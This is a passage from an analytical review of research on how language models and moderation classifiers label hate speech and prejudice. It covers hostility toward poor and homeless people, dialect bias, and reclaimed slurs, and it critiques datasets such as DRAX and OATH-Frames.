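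Class is such a category. The appendix lists all 125 groups without sorting them, but nine clearly concern class: poor people, beggars, hobos, "white trash", blue-collar workers, white-collar workers, rich people, one-percenters and the elite. The average therefore mixes hostility to the poor with hostility to the rich. If the four better-off groups averaged 0.45, for instance, the other six would average 0.66, close to the figure for migrants. Fasching and Lelkes don't discuss separate results for poor people, beggars or hobos, and "homeless people" is not on the list. Their class average doesn't measure hostility to the poor, though it is often the closest figure available.

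Slurs also widen the gap between categories. Five of the eight terms for sexual orientation are slurs, as are about three-quarters of the terms for race, while most of the class terms are neutral. The systems gave an average score of 0.616 to sentences that praised people but named them with the most severe anti-Black slur. That is higher than the average for hostile sentences about class groups, most of which urged serious harm or called for a specific hostile act. Comparing only the neutral terms, such as "poor people" and "Asians", would give a fairer estimate of the effect of the group itself.

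Scores varied more by system than by category. Mistral's moderation service gave hostile sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. A platform that switched suppliers could therefore remove more or less abuse of a group without changing its rules.

False alarms were rarer. Positive sentences without slurs scored below 0.02 on average in most systems, but around 0.1 in Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. Mistral's service scored praise of white-collar workers above 0.1, so a harmless statement about class can raise the score.

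### Thresholds that differ by group

Turning a score into a label requires a threshold. Mistral's moderation service flagged everything above 0.629, and OpenAI's flagged text from about 0.40, regardless of which group the sentence named. The general-purpose models gave both a score and a decision but stated no threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes estimated one for each group.

They did this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of a flag at each score:

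P(flag) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The threshold is the score at which the chance of a flag is 50%, which equals −a ÷ b. In an invented example, b is 12 for both groups and a is −4.8 for the first and −6 for the second, so their thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5. A sentence that scores 0.45 then has a 65% chance of a flag if it names the first group and a 35% chance if it names the second, even though the model rated both versions equally hateful.

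The real thresholds varied at least this much. Mistral Large's threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything that contained some slurs, so their threshold for those slurs was effectively zero.

These extreme thresholds need careful interpretation. If a model flags almost every sentence about a group, few unflagged sentences remain to show where the threshold lies, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms, so its thresholds for slurs are based only on the sentences it did score. A high threshold doesn't necessarily mean less protection, since sentences with slurs usually score well above it.

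Using the same cut-off for every group doesn't remove the bias either. If a service scores the same insult at 0.7 when it targets one group and 0.35 when it targets another, a cut-off of 0.4 flags only the first. Anyone who turns scores into labels should therefore compare the flag rates for matched sentences about each group.

### A narrow definition or prejudice?

The low scores for class could result from definitions of hate speech that leave out class, such as the one Fasching and Lelkes give in their paper. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition of the hate category in OpenAI's moderation service, which lists caste but not class.

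The ranking of the categories fits this explanation fairly well. Class ranks near education, ideology and interest groups, which hate speech definitions also tend to omit, and the more commonly protected traits are mostly at the top. Prejudice against poor people would not explain why hostility to political groups scores just as low. But the systems can't have applied a strict definition, or hostile sentences about class would have scored close to zero. They apparently treated these sentences as partly hateful, perhaps because of the violent endings.

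Before the main experiment, Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts, some of which included a definition of hate speech, on 1,000 sentences. Each model gave very similar answers whichever prompt it received, with agreement above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that a better definition wouldn't fix the labels. The evidence is weak because only 8% of the 125 groups are class groups, so their labels could change a lot while overall agreement stayed high. The definitions may also have left out class.

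Chance and Chang came closer to testing the effect of a rule by changing the policy while keeping the posts fixed. They studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. One of the systems they tested was ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When they added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang regard the change in probabilities as a general fall that also raises the risk of missing real abuse. But the new line did some good, because the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones.

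A similar experiment could test whether the gap between class and race comes from the definition or from prejudice. Researchers would score the same sentences under the usual definition and under one that names poverty and housing status. If the gap disappeared under the second definition, the definition was the cause. If it remained with slurs excluded, that would be much better evidence of prejudice. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that definitions and slurs account for a good part of the gap, with prejudice possible but unproven.

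The distinction matters to a researcher choosing a remedy, though it matters less to a homeless person reading the abuse that a platform leaves up. Someone who asks a model to find harmful generalisations, with a definition that mentions homeless people, is not using the hate speech category, so the low scores for class may not apply to that task.

Template sentences also don't resemble most posts. They contain no jokes, quotations or replies, and a call for extermination is easier to recognise as hostile than a remark about someone dressing as if they were homeless. Several hostile phrases, such as "diluting our heritage", make sense when applied to migrants but very little when applied to poor people. There were no human ratings of the sentences to compare the scores with, although the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes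 a planned follow-up that would add them. The general-purpose models have newer versions, and Perspective's owner is withdrawing it, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Housing status in medical decisions

The clearest experiment that swaps housing status tests clinical decisions rather than labels for posts. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, rewriting each with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

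UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation for patients described as unhoused, Black or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in a separate experiment on stomach and bowel complaints, using 136,000 responses from ten models. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the comparison group, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If models recommended the assessment for 20% of the comparison group, odds 1.63 times as high would mean a rate of about 29%.

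Housing can be relevant to care, so a different recommendation isn't automatically prejudice. A doctor might reasonably ask a patient without a home about safety, medicines and stress. But UCSF reports that the extra recommendations in the emergency cases did not match what doctors would advise, which makes relevance to care a weaker explanation for them. The results show that a few words about housing can change a model's judgement when the other facts stay the same, but not in which direction a post's label would change. A model that links homelessness with mental illness might accept that stereotype in a post as true, or might recognise it more readily.

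### When only the dialect changes

Researchers found dialect bias in hate speech labels before LLM annotation existed. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used collections of labelled posts. Classifiers trained on those collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Real tweets in two dialects can also differ in content, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. In the paper's experiment, human annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so some of the bias was in the reference labels.

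Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared what LLMs express when a prompt names a person's race with what they express when only the dialect suggests it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, summarise the result as covert racism: models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative judgements when only dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained further on human feedback. That training seems to have made the models avoid negative statements when a prompt names a group, but to have changed much less of what they associate with the group's speech.

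Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused more requests when the user's profile stated that he was Black, but refused almost none when the instruction was in African American English. They used a single rewritten instruction for each dialect, so the particular phrasing may explain part of the difference. Their experiment also tested how models reply to users, whereas annotation requires a model to label someone else's words.

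*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports two experiments on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. One experiment changed only the name in short self-introductions. The other rewrote 15 introductions and 20 messages from standard American English into African American English, using nine grammatical features such as "ain't" and a dropped "is". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

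| Change in the share of "yes" answers for African American English | Average, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Would be hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |
| Poor | +7.8 | 16 of 19 |

The largest drop is in "professional tone", but it is not the most troubling, since some people use the phrase to mean standard grammar. A message's grammar doesn't make it more toxic or its writer a criminal. Llama 4 Maverick never answered that the writers of the introductions in standard English had been in prison, but did so for 22% of the versions in African American English. For drug use, the figure rose from 0.4% to 26.9%.

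Names had much smaller effects than dialect, sometimes in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, while dialect lowered the same rating by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that outsiders can most easily check. This fits the earlier finding about covert prejudice, and it means a test using only names could make a biased model look fair. For Hispanic names, 18 of the 19 models gave more "poor" answers, but the increase averaged only 2.2 points and was statistically significant in just one model.

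The toxicity result rests on only 20 pairs of messages, and testing many models doesn't make up for that. A gap of 9.1 points over 20 messages amounts to fewer than two messages changing label, and because every model read the same pairs, an odd rewrite in one or two of them could push all the models the same way. All the messages expressed confrontation or frustration. Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying rules, and native speakers might have chosen other words. The models read ten texts at a time with both dialects mixed, which may have made the contrast stronger. The direction of the gap is probably right, because it agrees well with earlier work, but its size in real posts is unknown.

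An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss a bias of this size. If a researcher checks 200 posts against reference labels and 20 of them are in African American English, a 9-point rise in toxic labels would affect about two posts, too few to distinguish from chance. Törnberg makes the same general point about small validation samples. Checking matched pairs is a better use of effort because each post serves as its own comparison.

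Dialect matters for posts about poverty mainly because of who writes them. If a model rates some people's ordinary speech as angrier or more toxic, it may flag a harmless account of eviction because of the writer's dialect. None of these experiments tested such posts, and dialects associated with class have been studied far less than those associated with race.

### Slurs used by the people they insult

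Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem, since the same word can be an attack or a sign of friendship. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested three LLMs on posts containing slurs for gender-queer people. Even when the prompt stated that the writer belonged to the group, the models' F1 for identifying harmful posts was at most 0.39. Examples that explained in-group language helped. In another test, which changed only the slur in each post, the models scored some slurs as more harmful than others, so the score depended partly on the word itself.

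Chance and Chang tested eight newer and older LLM systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. Overall, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. WildGuard was designed to check requests to a chatbot, so this result is partly a reason not to use it on posts.

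The three sets contain different posts, so the difference between the slurs can't be attributed to the slurs alone. One set may have been harder to label. Giving the models explicit definitions improved F1 in four systems and lowered it in two, and the models' explanations began to repeat the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. Instructing a model to respect reclaimed language may therefore make its explanations more convincing without improving its labels.

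Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that such false alarms have the same cause as missed abuse: systems judge a message by how it looks instead of what it does. If they are right, a model that flags friendly slang should also miss contempt in polite language, which is how many people express hostility to the poor. Their own test gives the argument only limited support. Of the five open systems they tried in eleven languages, only one had its worst false alarms and its worst misses in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company.

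### Changing what the model has read

The experiments so far change the text and measure the label, so they can't show where a model's bias came from. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the model's training data instead. They made copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained each copy further on one of four collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They removed likely hate speech from these collections. They then used the same labelled examples to train every copy to detect hate speech, so any consistent difference between the copies came from the political texts.

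| Performance on hate speech against each group, out of 100 | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against White people. The pattern was less clear for other groups. For men, training on right-leaning news gave the best result, but training on right-leaning Reddit gave the worst. Most of the gaps are between one and three points, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much the group results vary between training runs, so the smaller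 gaps may be noise.

Overall performance scores showed little of this. On one of the two hate speech datasets, F1 ranged only from 80.19 to 81.77 across the four copies. Combining the copies' answers raised F1 to 83.57, which suggests that the copies made partly different mistakes.

This is good evidence that ordinary, mostly non-hateful text can change which abuse a model catches. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current LLMs, which learn from far more varied text and usually follow a written prompt without being trained on labelled examples. None of the ten target groups was defined by class, but the same method could test whether training a model on more articles that blame poor people for their poverty makes it worse at recognising contempt for them.

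## Expert-labelled posts about poverty

Other researchers use real posts. Specialists label a sample, one or more models label the same posts, and the researchers study where the labels differ. This is much closer to how LLMs annotate posts in practice than tests with template sentences. But the researchers no longer hold everything except the group constant, so a model could score low because the posts are hard, the codebook is vague or the specialists are biased, as well as because the model is prejudiced.

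### Early studies

Research on toxic language paid little attention to poor people until recently. Kiritchenko and colleagues argued this in a 2023 position paper, *Aporophobia*. According to *A Bayesian Quantification of Aporophobia and the Aggravating Effect of Low–Wealth Contexts* (Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch, 2024), the position paper argued that aporophobia is visible online and may worsen prejudice against other groups. It also argued that existing collections of toxic posts contained too few examples of it for models to learn from.

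Brate and colleagues then counted words in Reddit comments from early 2015. They compared 215,405 comments containing phrases such as "poor people" or "on welfare" with 258,124 containing phrases such as "rich people" or "millionaires". Terms for mental illness appeared in 3,331 of the comments about poor people and 359 of those about rich people, a rate about 11 times as high. The ratio was about 7 for terms for addiction but only 1.5 for prison. Word counts can't show whether a comment repeats a stereotype or disputes it, and some of the gap probably comes from ordinary discussion of services for homeless people.

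In *The Crime of Being Poor*, Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2024) used an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label which of 486,281 sentences about poor people, taken from tweets in eight countries, linked poverty with crime. The model applied that label to 9.1% of the sentences from the United States, 7.6% from Canada, about 5% each from Kenya, Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, and 2.6% from India. South Africa had a lower share than the United States even though it has more crime, inequality and unemployment. The researchers therefore suspect that the American and Canadian belief in equal opportunity plays a part, since it makes poverty look like a personal failure.

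The label covered both sentences that call poor people thieves and sentences that complain about the police picking on them, so these percentages don't rank the countries by prejudice. The mix also seems to differ between countries. American and Canadian sentences more often described homeless people as criminals, while those from Nigeria, Kenya and India more often protested that the law applies only to the poor.

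The model also labelled too many sentences as linking poverty with crime. In a random test sample of 400 sentences, the researchers found such a link in 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on this sample was 0.97, but a program that never found a link would have scored the same. The other published scores, including an F1 of 0.67 for the link, mean that the model flagged either 18 sentences, 10 of them correctly, or 21 sentences, 11 of them correctly. In either case, nearly half of its flags were false alarms. The sample had only 50 sentences per country, too few to show whether false alarms were more common for some countries. If the model often flagged complaints that a state is overrun with both crime and homelessness, which the codebook does not count as a link, its errors would account for part of the American lead.

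### How DRAX was made

Most of the same researchers separated critics from accusers in their next dataset, DRAX (Direct and Reported Aporophobia on X), which Curto and colleagues published in 2025. They first had to find enough relevant tweets. Few tweets about poor people express contempt, so labelling a random sample would waste the experts' time. Searching for a list of insults would mostly miss contempt expressed in other words.

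The researchers collected tweets from August to November 2022 that contained mostly neutral phrases, such as "poor people", "homeless" and "low-income". They hid these phrases and used topic-modelling software to group a random 600,000 of the tweets by content. The software found 142 topics and left about 42% of the tweets ungrouped. The researchers chose 15 topics in which they expected to find aporophobia, including drugs, crime, refugees, encampments, smell and blame. They drew about 250 tweets from each of the four broadest topics and about 100 from each of the others, spreading them as evenly as they could over the three months and six regional groups. Tweets from Africa, South Asia and Oceania were only about 1% of those collected but make up 38% of the final dataset.

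This method finds far more aporophobia than random sampling would, but the harmless tweets it collects are unusually hard to classify. They typically mention poor people alongside drugs, theft or refugees, so a model will probably produce more false positives on DRAX than on everyday posts about poverty. DRAX also has no tweets from the other 127 topics. The search left out insults such as "trailer trash" because people mostly used them against individuals who weren't poor.

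Two of the researchers labelled 25 tweets from each topic to develop written guidelines, with advice from charities and public bodies that work on poverty. They then trained a third researcher, and two people independently labelled each tweet. The two labellers agreed on 71% of the tweets and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers discarded 13 tweets that lacked context, which left 1,816.

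### Voicing prejudice and reporting it

The experts labelled 520 of the tweets (29%) *Direct*, meaning the writer voices aporophobic views, and 723 (40%) *Reporting*, meaning the writer describes or criticises other people's aporophobic views. They labelled the remaining 573 (32%) *None*.

The researchers also devised a finer taxonomy based on *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), in which the American psychologist Gordon Allport ranked the ways people act on prejudice.

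| Allport's degree | What it looks like in tweets about poor people | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Antilocution (hostile talk) | Calling poor people lazy, dirty, addicted or criminal | Direct or Reporting |
| Avoidance and fear | Praising a town because it has no homeless people | Direct or Reporting |
| Discrimination | Describing laws that are enforced only against the poor | Reporting |
| Physical attack | Describing the beating of a homeless man | Reporting |
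| Extermination | Describing killings driven partly by contempt for the poor | Reporting |

The labelling scheme has themes below the degrees, such as addiction, crime, hygiene and mental illness. Two tweets, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, illustrate it.

In the first post, the writer claims that poor people steal when they could get a job. This is the writer's own negative belief about poor people as a group, so the label is Direct. The writer insults poor people but doesn't mention avoiding them, so the degree is antilocution. The themes are crime and laziness.

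The writer of the second tweet objects to the assumption that people become homeless because of drugs. The writer has never taken drugs but was homeless for a year after a divorce. The tweet counts as Reporting because the writer attributes the stereotype that homeless people are addicts to others and rejects it. Its degree is antilocution and its theme is addiction.

Rebuttals count as Reporting under the guidelines because the researchers think even a well-meant denial acknowledges the stereotype and may reinforce it. This is reasonable for tracking how often a stereotype comes up, but it would be a bad way to decide which posts to delete.

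The taxonomy is less consistent at its severe end. Discrimination, attack and extermination can only be Reporting, on the grounds that they happen in the world and a tweet can only describe them. Yet the example for extermination is a statement that poor people should be euthanised, which expresses the writer's own view. The guidelines classify a similar demand, to jail homeless people and start work camps, as Direct antilocution. By that logic, the call for euthanasia is also antilocution, the same degree as a joke about smell. This doesn't affect the published labels, because the researchers applied only the three main classes to the tweets. Some collections about homelessness have finer labels, such as the 16 categories in *Not in My Backyard* (2025).

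### The scores

Curto and colleagues trained four small language models on the 1,230 tweets from the first two months and tested them on the 586 from the last month. RoBERTa scored highest, with an F1 of 0.64, and the others scored between 0.61 and 0.63. These figures are averages of the F1 scores for the three classes, weighted by class size. They also tested five LLMs on the same tweets, after trying 20 prompts and keeping the best one for each model. The few-shot prompts included nine labelled examples, three per class.

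| Model | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With 586 tweets, the margin of error is about four points, so RoBERTa and few-shot GPT-4o are effectively tied. The researchers think RoBERTa may be good enough to track large shifts in public attitudes, but not for finer analysis. Even tracking large shifts depends on the errors staying constant over time, which can't be checked with one month of test data.

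The comparison was also harder for the LLMs. RoBERTa learned from over a thousand labelled tweets, so it picked up labelling conventions that the prompts left out. Under the guidelines, for example, linking poor people with crime is aporophobic even when the link is based on facts. The experts also labelled as Direct a tweet that called being homeless the scariest thing in the world. GPT-4o's prompt gave only a short definition of each class and mentioned neither point. Many thoughtful people would label that tweet None, and a model that did the same would be marked wrong without having shown prejudice.

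The examples in the prompt may also have caused GPT-4o to mislabel tweets. All three None examples are upbeat sentences about charities, city programmes or research that helps the poor, but real None tweets include angry ones, such as a complaint that it is disgusting to steal from the poor. A model that generalised from the examples could assign such tweets to one of the other classes.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no published DRAX results for newer ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would do, especially one given the full guidelines.

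The researchers also trained RoBERTa only on tweets from the North American and "Other" groups. Its F1 fell by 11 points on tweets from Oceania and 7 points on those from Africa, and they conclude that balanced regional sampling matters. It probably does, but the training set was also much smaller. F1 for "Other" fell by 6 points even though that group was still in the training set, so only the drop for Oceania is clearly larger than the smaller training set might have caused.

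General toxicity detectors did worse. In a test described in an appendix, which counted Direct tweets as toxic and all others as non-toxic, two popular detectors had accuracies of 63% and 67%. About 70% of the tweets were not Direct, so a program that labelled every tweet non-toxic would have been more accurate than both. A version of RoBERTa trained on DRAX for the same task reached 79%. The detectors failed partly because of a mismatch in definitions, since no toxicity detector should flag someone for being afraid of homelessness. Even so, their failure means that researchers can't measure contempt for the poor by running posts through a toxicity detector.

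### What the classifier got wrong

Curto and colleagues examined RoBERTa's errors in detail but not the LLMs' errors, so GPT-4o may have made different ones. RoBERTa did worst on harmless tweets, labelling more than half of the None class as Direct or Reporting.

Some errors concerned who was accusing whom. One tweet reported that a pharmacist and the director of a homeless shelter had been caught dealing opioids at the shelter. RoBERTa labelled it Direct, although the tweet did not accuse homeless people of anything. It gave the same label to a tweet saying that people wrongly assume the homeless to be addicts, drinkers and ex-offenders.

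RoBERTa also got the direction of an association wrong. Under the guidelines, it is aporophobic to say that all homeless people are addicts, but not to say that addiction can lead to homelessness. The experts gave the label None to a warning that anyone who takes heroin will end up homeless and in the gutter, but RoBERTa labelled it Direct. The experts were inconsistent too, since they gave the label Direct to a tweet that makes much the same claim, telling people that they won't be homeless if they leave out drugs and alcohol. That tweet does sound more like blame, but a careful reader could easily give both the same label.

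RoBERTa also misclassified tweets because of their tone, tending to label formal ones Reporting and informal ones Direct. One tweet made a measured argument that crime keeps businesses out of poor areas, and RoBERTa labelled it Reporting when the experts considered it Direct. A chatty reply said that the government should be able to house both migrants and homeless people, and RoBERTa labelled it Direct when the experts considered it Reporting.

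Finally, RoBERTa labelled too many tweets about refugees as Direct. In the topic on immigrants and refugees, 57% of the tweets were Direct, and the classifier seems to have learned to associate the topic with hostility. For example, it gave the Direct label to a tweet that only expressed sadness at the number of refugees and homeless people in the world.

### Prejudice or difficulty?

Most of these errors seem to come from the difficulty of the task. Telling a rebuttal from an endorsement is hard whichever group a post is about, and even the experts initially disagreed on 29% of the tweets.

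The refugee error looks more like bias. RoBERTa learned to associate refugees with hostility from a training sample that the researchers had deliberately filled with hostile tweets, then applied that association to harmless ones. A platform using this classifier would probably remove sympathetic posts about refugees more often than sympathetic posts about other people, whether or not the classifier has anything like contempt for refugees. An LLM with a zero-shot prompt can't have learned the association from DRAX, but it could have learned a similar one from its original training text.

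The tone error could also be unfair to people who write informally. If a model treats informal wording as a sign of hostility, it will flag more of their harmless posts. Törnberg's experiments with African American English suggest that this is a real risk with LLMs.

RoBERTa may have mislabelled the tweet about the shelter because it failed to identify who was dealing the drugs, or because it linked "homeless" with "opioids" so strongly that the rest of the sentence had no effect on the label. Replacing the shelter with a student residence would help to show which explanation is right, and DRAX has many other tweets suited to this test.

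Research on other groups gives some idea of how LLMs handle rebuttals. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models on hateful statements and on expert replies that repeated some of the hateful wording to reject it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for genuine uses of the hateful language. In a separate test of hate speech detection, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, compared with 11.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for Perspective's toxicity score.

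In tests on hate speech and misinformation, Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies when it had missed the difference between using and mentioning harmful language, compared with 4.5% when it had recognised the difference. Prompts explaining the difference significantly reduced the errors.

The statements targeted groups such as Muslims, Jews and women, so a model can mislabel rebuttals without any special prejudice against the poor. The exact rates don't carry over to DRAX because the models are old and experts wrote the replies to hate speech, which were probably clearer than the average tweet.

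### Detecting prejudice against different groups

Comparing groups is another way to tell whether a model's errors come from prejudice or from the difficulty of the texts. If a model missed more prejudice against poor people than against other groups in equally hard texts, difficulty would not explain the gap. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to this comparison in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, although their texts are not matched for difficulty. They combined 12 English datasets into 46,781 texts labelled for bias based on nine characteristics, including race, religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. Their prompt defined each category and named people in poverty, rich people and homeless people as possible targets of socioeconomic bias.

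The table gives error rates for all nine categories together. The few-shot prompts contained ten labelled examples similar to the text in question.

| Model | False alarm rate, zero-shot | False alarm rate, few-shot | False benign rate, zero-shot | False benign rate, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 56% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 55% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 75% | 11% | 2% |
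| GLM-4 9B | 77% | 78% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18% | 19% | 44% | 36% |

The four general-purpose models wrongly flagged more than half of the unbiased texts as biased, with or without examples in the prompt. Llama Guard, a guardrail model, wrongly flagged far fewer but missed more than a third of the biased texts. The best small model trained on the task, a version of DeBERTa, wrongly flagged about 20% of the unbiased texts and missed less than 8% of the biased ones.

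Much of this doesn't show in the F1 scores. In the zero-shot test, the general-purpose models scored between 0.82 and 0.84. The published error rates imply that about 74% of the test texts were biased, so a program that flagged every text would have scored slightly higher, about 0.85.

Majumdar and colleagues show the results for each category only in charts, but they describe the main patterns. The models trained on the task did best on socioeconomic status and worst on nationality. Among the prompted models, Llama 3.1 70B did best in nearly every category, while Qwen 2.5 72B did worse in several of the rarer categories, including socioeconomic status.

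The trained models' result is evidence that prejudice about class isn't inherently hard to detect. It also fits the explanation that hate speech systems give class groups low scores because their definitions leave class out. Qwen's weaker result suggests that naming poor people in the prompt isn't always enough, though the category's rarity may explain some of that weakness. When a category is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, which lowers F1.

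A problem with the labels makes the good result for class less convincing. Some of the class texts come from BBQ, the question-answering benchmark. Majumdar and colleagues joined each clear story to an answer and labelled the combined text biased if the answer matched a stereotype. In the invented example of Ana and Ruth, a text saying that Ana, who grew up poor, missed her payments and is behind on the rent would count as biased. The same text about Ruth, who grew up rich, would count as unbiased, although each conclusion is true in its story.

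A model trained on such texts can score well by flagging any story in which the poorer person does something wrong. It might then flag a tenant's honest account of falling behind on the rent. The published scores don't show how much of the result for class comes from these texts, so it would be worth recalculating them without BBQ.

The two research teams also label rebuttals differently. Majumdar and colleagues' prompt counts a text that challenges a stereotype as safe, whereas DRAX labels it Reporting. The tweet from the person who became homeless after a divorce would therefore be "safe" in one study and reported aporophobia in the other. A model that followed one team's rule perfectly would appear to make errors when scored against the other team's labels.

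## Expert-labelled posts about homelessness

Two research teams have tested LLMs on texts about homelessness, using more detailed labels than the three in DRAX. In the first study, GPT-4 applied most labels too freely but missed half of the harmful generalisations. In the second, six models found far more opposition to shelters than human annotators did in the same texts. How much of that excess is error depends partly on how many annotators must agree before a text counts as NIMBY.

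### GPT-4 and six people

For OATH-Frames, four experts and two annotators they had trained read about 5,300 tweets. They set aside 1,200 that were unclear, irrelevant or about the writer's own homelessness, and labelled the other 4,100 using nine categories, which Ranjit and colleagues call frames. Three frames cover criticism of government, society, and how money and aid are allocated, and one covers solutions. The other five concern how the public sees homeless people: personal encounters, media portrayals, who deserves help, NIMBY and harmful generalisation.

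All six people and GPT-4 labelled the same 280 tweets. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each person and averaged the results, which gave a precision of 0.39, a recall of 0.64 and a macro-F1 of 0.46. When they scored the six people against one another, macro-F1 was 0.55.

These averages understate how well GPT-4 recognised frames. The paper presents them as averages over the nine frames, but they match its detailed results only if they include a tenth label, for tweets that annotators were meant to set aside. GPT-4 scored 0.04 on that label and the people scored 0.75. On the nine frames alone, GPT-4 averaged 0.51 and the people averaged 0.53, which is a tiny difference for a sample of 280 tweets.

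| Frame | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 F1 | F1 after expert checking | F1 among the six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government critique | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Deserving or undeserving | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Personal interaction | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Harmful generalisation | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| NIMBY | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

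NIMBY had the lowest scores of the nine frames, for people as well as for GPT-4. The six people agreed with one another even less than GPT-4 agreed with them. The label is rare, so these scores are based on only a few tweets, but they suggest that the codebook didn't define NIMBY clearly enough.

GPT-4 often read too much into tweets, despite being prompted not to. The writer of one tweet asked whether someone was helping homeless British people, including veterans. GPT-4 labelled the tweet a personal interaction with a homeless person, reasoning that asking about someone's actions towards homeless people is a form of interaction.

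For harmful generalisations, missed posts were as much of a problem as false alarms. Recall was 0.48, which means a false benign rate of 52%. The prompt may have caused some of these misses. The experts also gave the harmful generalisation label to tweets that rebut a stereotype, but GPT-4's prompt mentions such tweets only under solutions. A model that followed the prompt exactly would therefore have left the label off all of these tweets, and each omission would have been scored as a failure to notice a harmful stereotype.

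The researchers did revise other definitions after reading GPT-4's explanations. In one tweet, the writer complained that a company had given him the "homeless edition" of its product. GPT-4 first labelled this a criticism of government. The researchers expanded the definition of harmful generalisation to cover comparisons that use homelessness to mean something bad, and GPT-4 then labelled the tweet correctly.

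### What expert checking left out

Having experts check GPT-4's labels was more than six times as fast as labelling from scratch, and it raised macro-F1 by 6 points, to 0.52. Most of the improvement was in labels that GPT-4 had overused. Precision for the deservingness label rose from 0.32 to 0.56. Recall for harmful generalisation stayed at 0.48 because the experts only removed labels.

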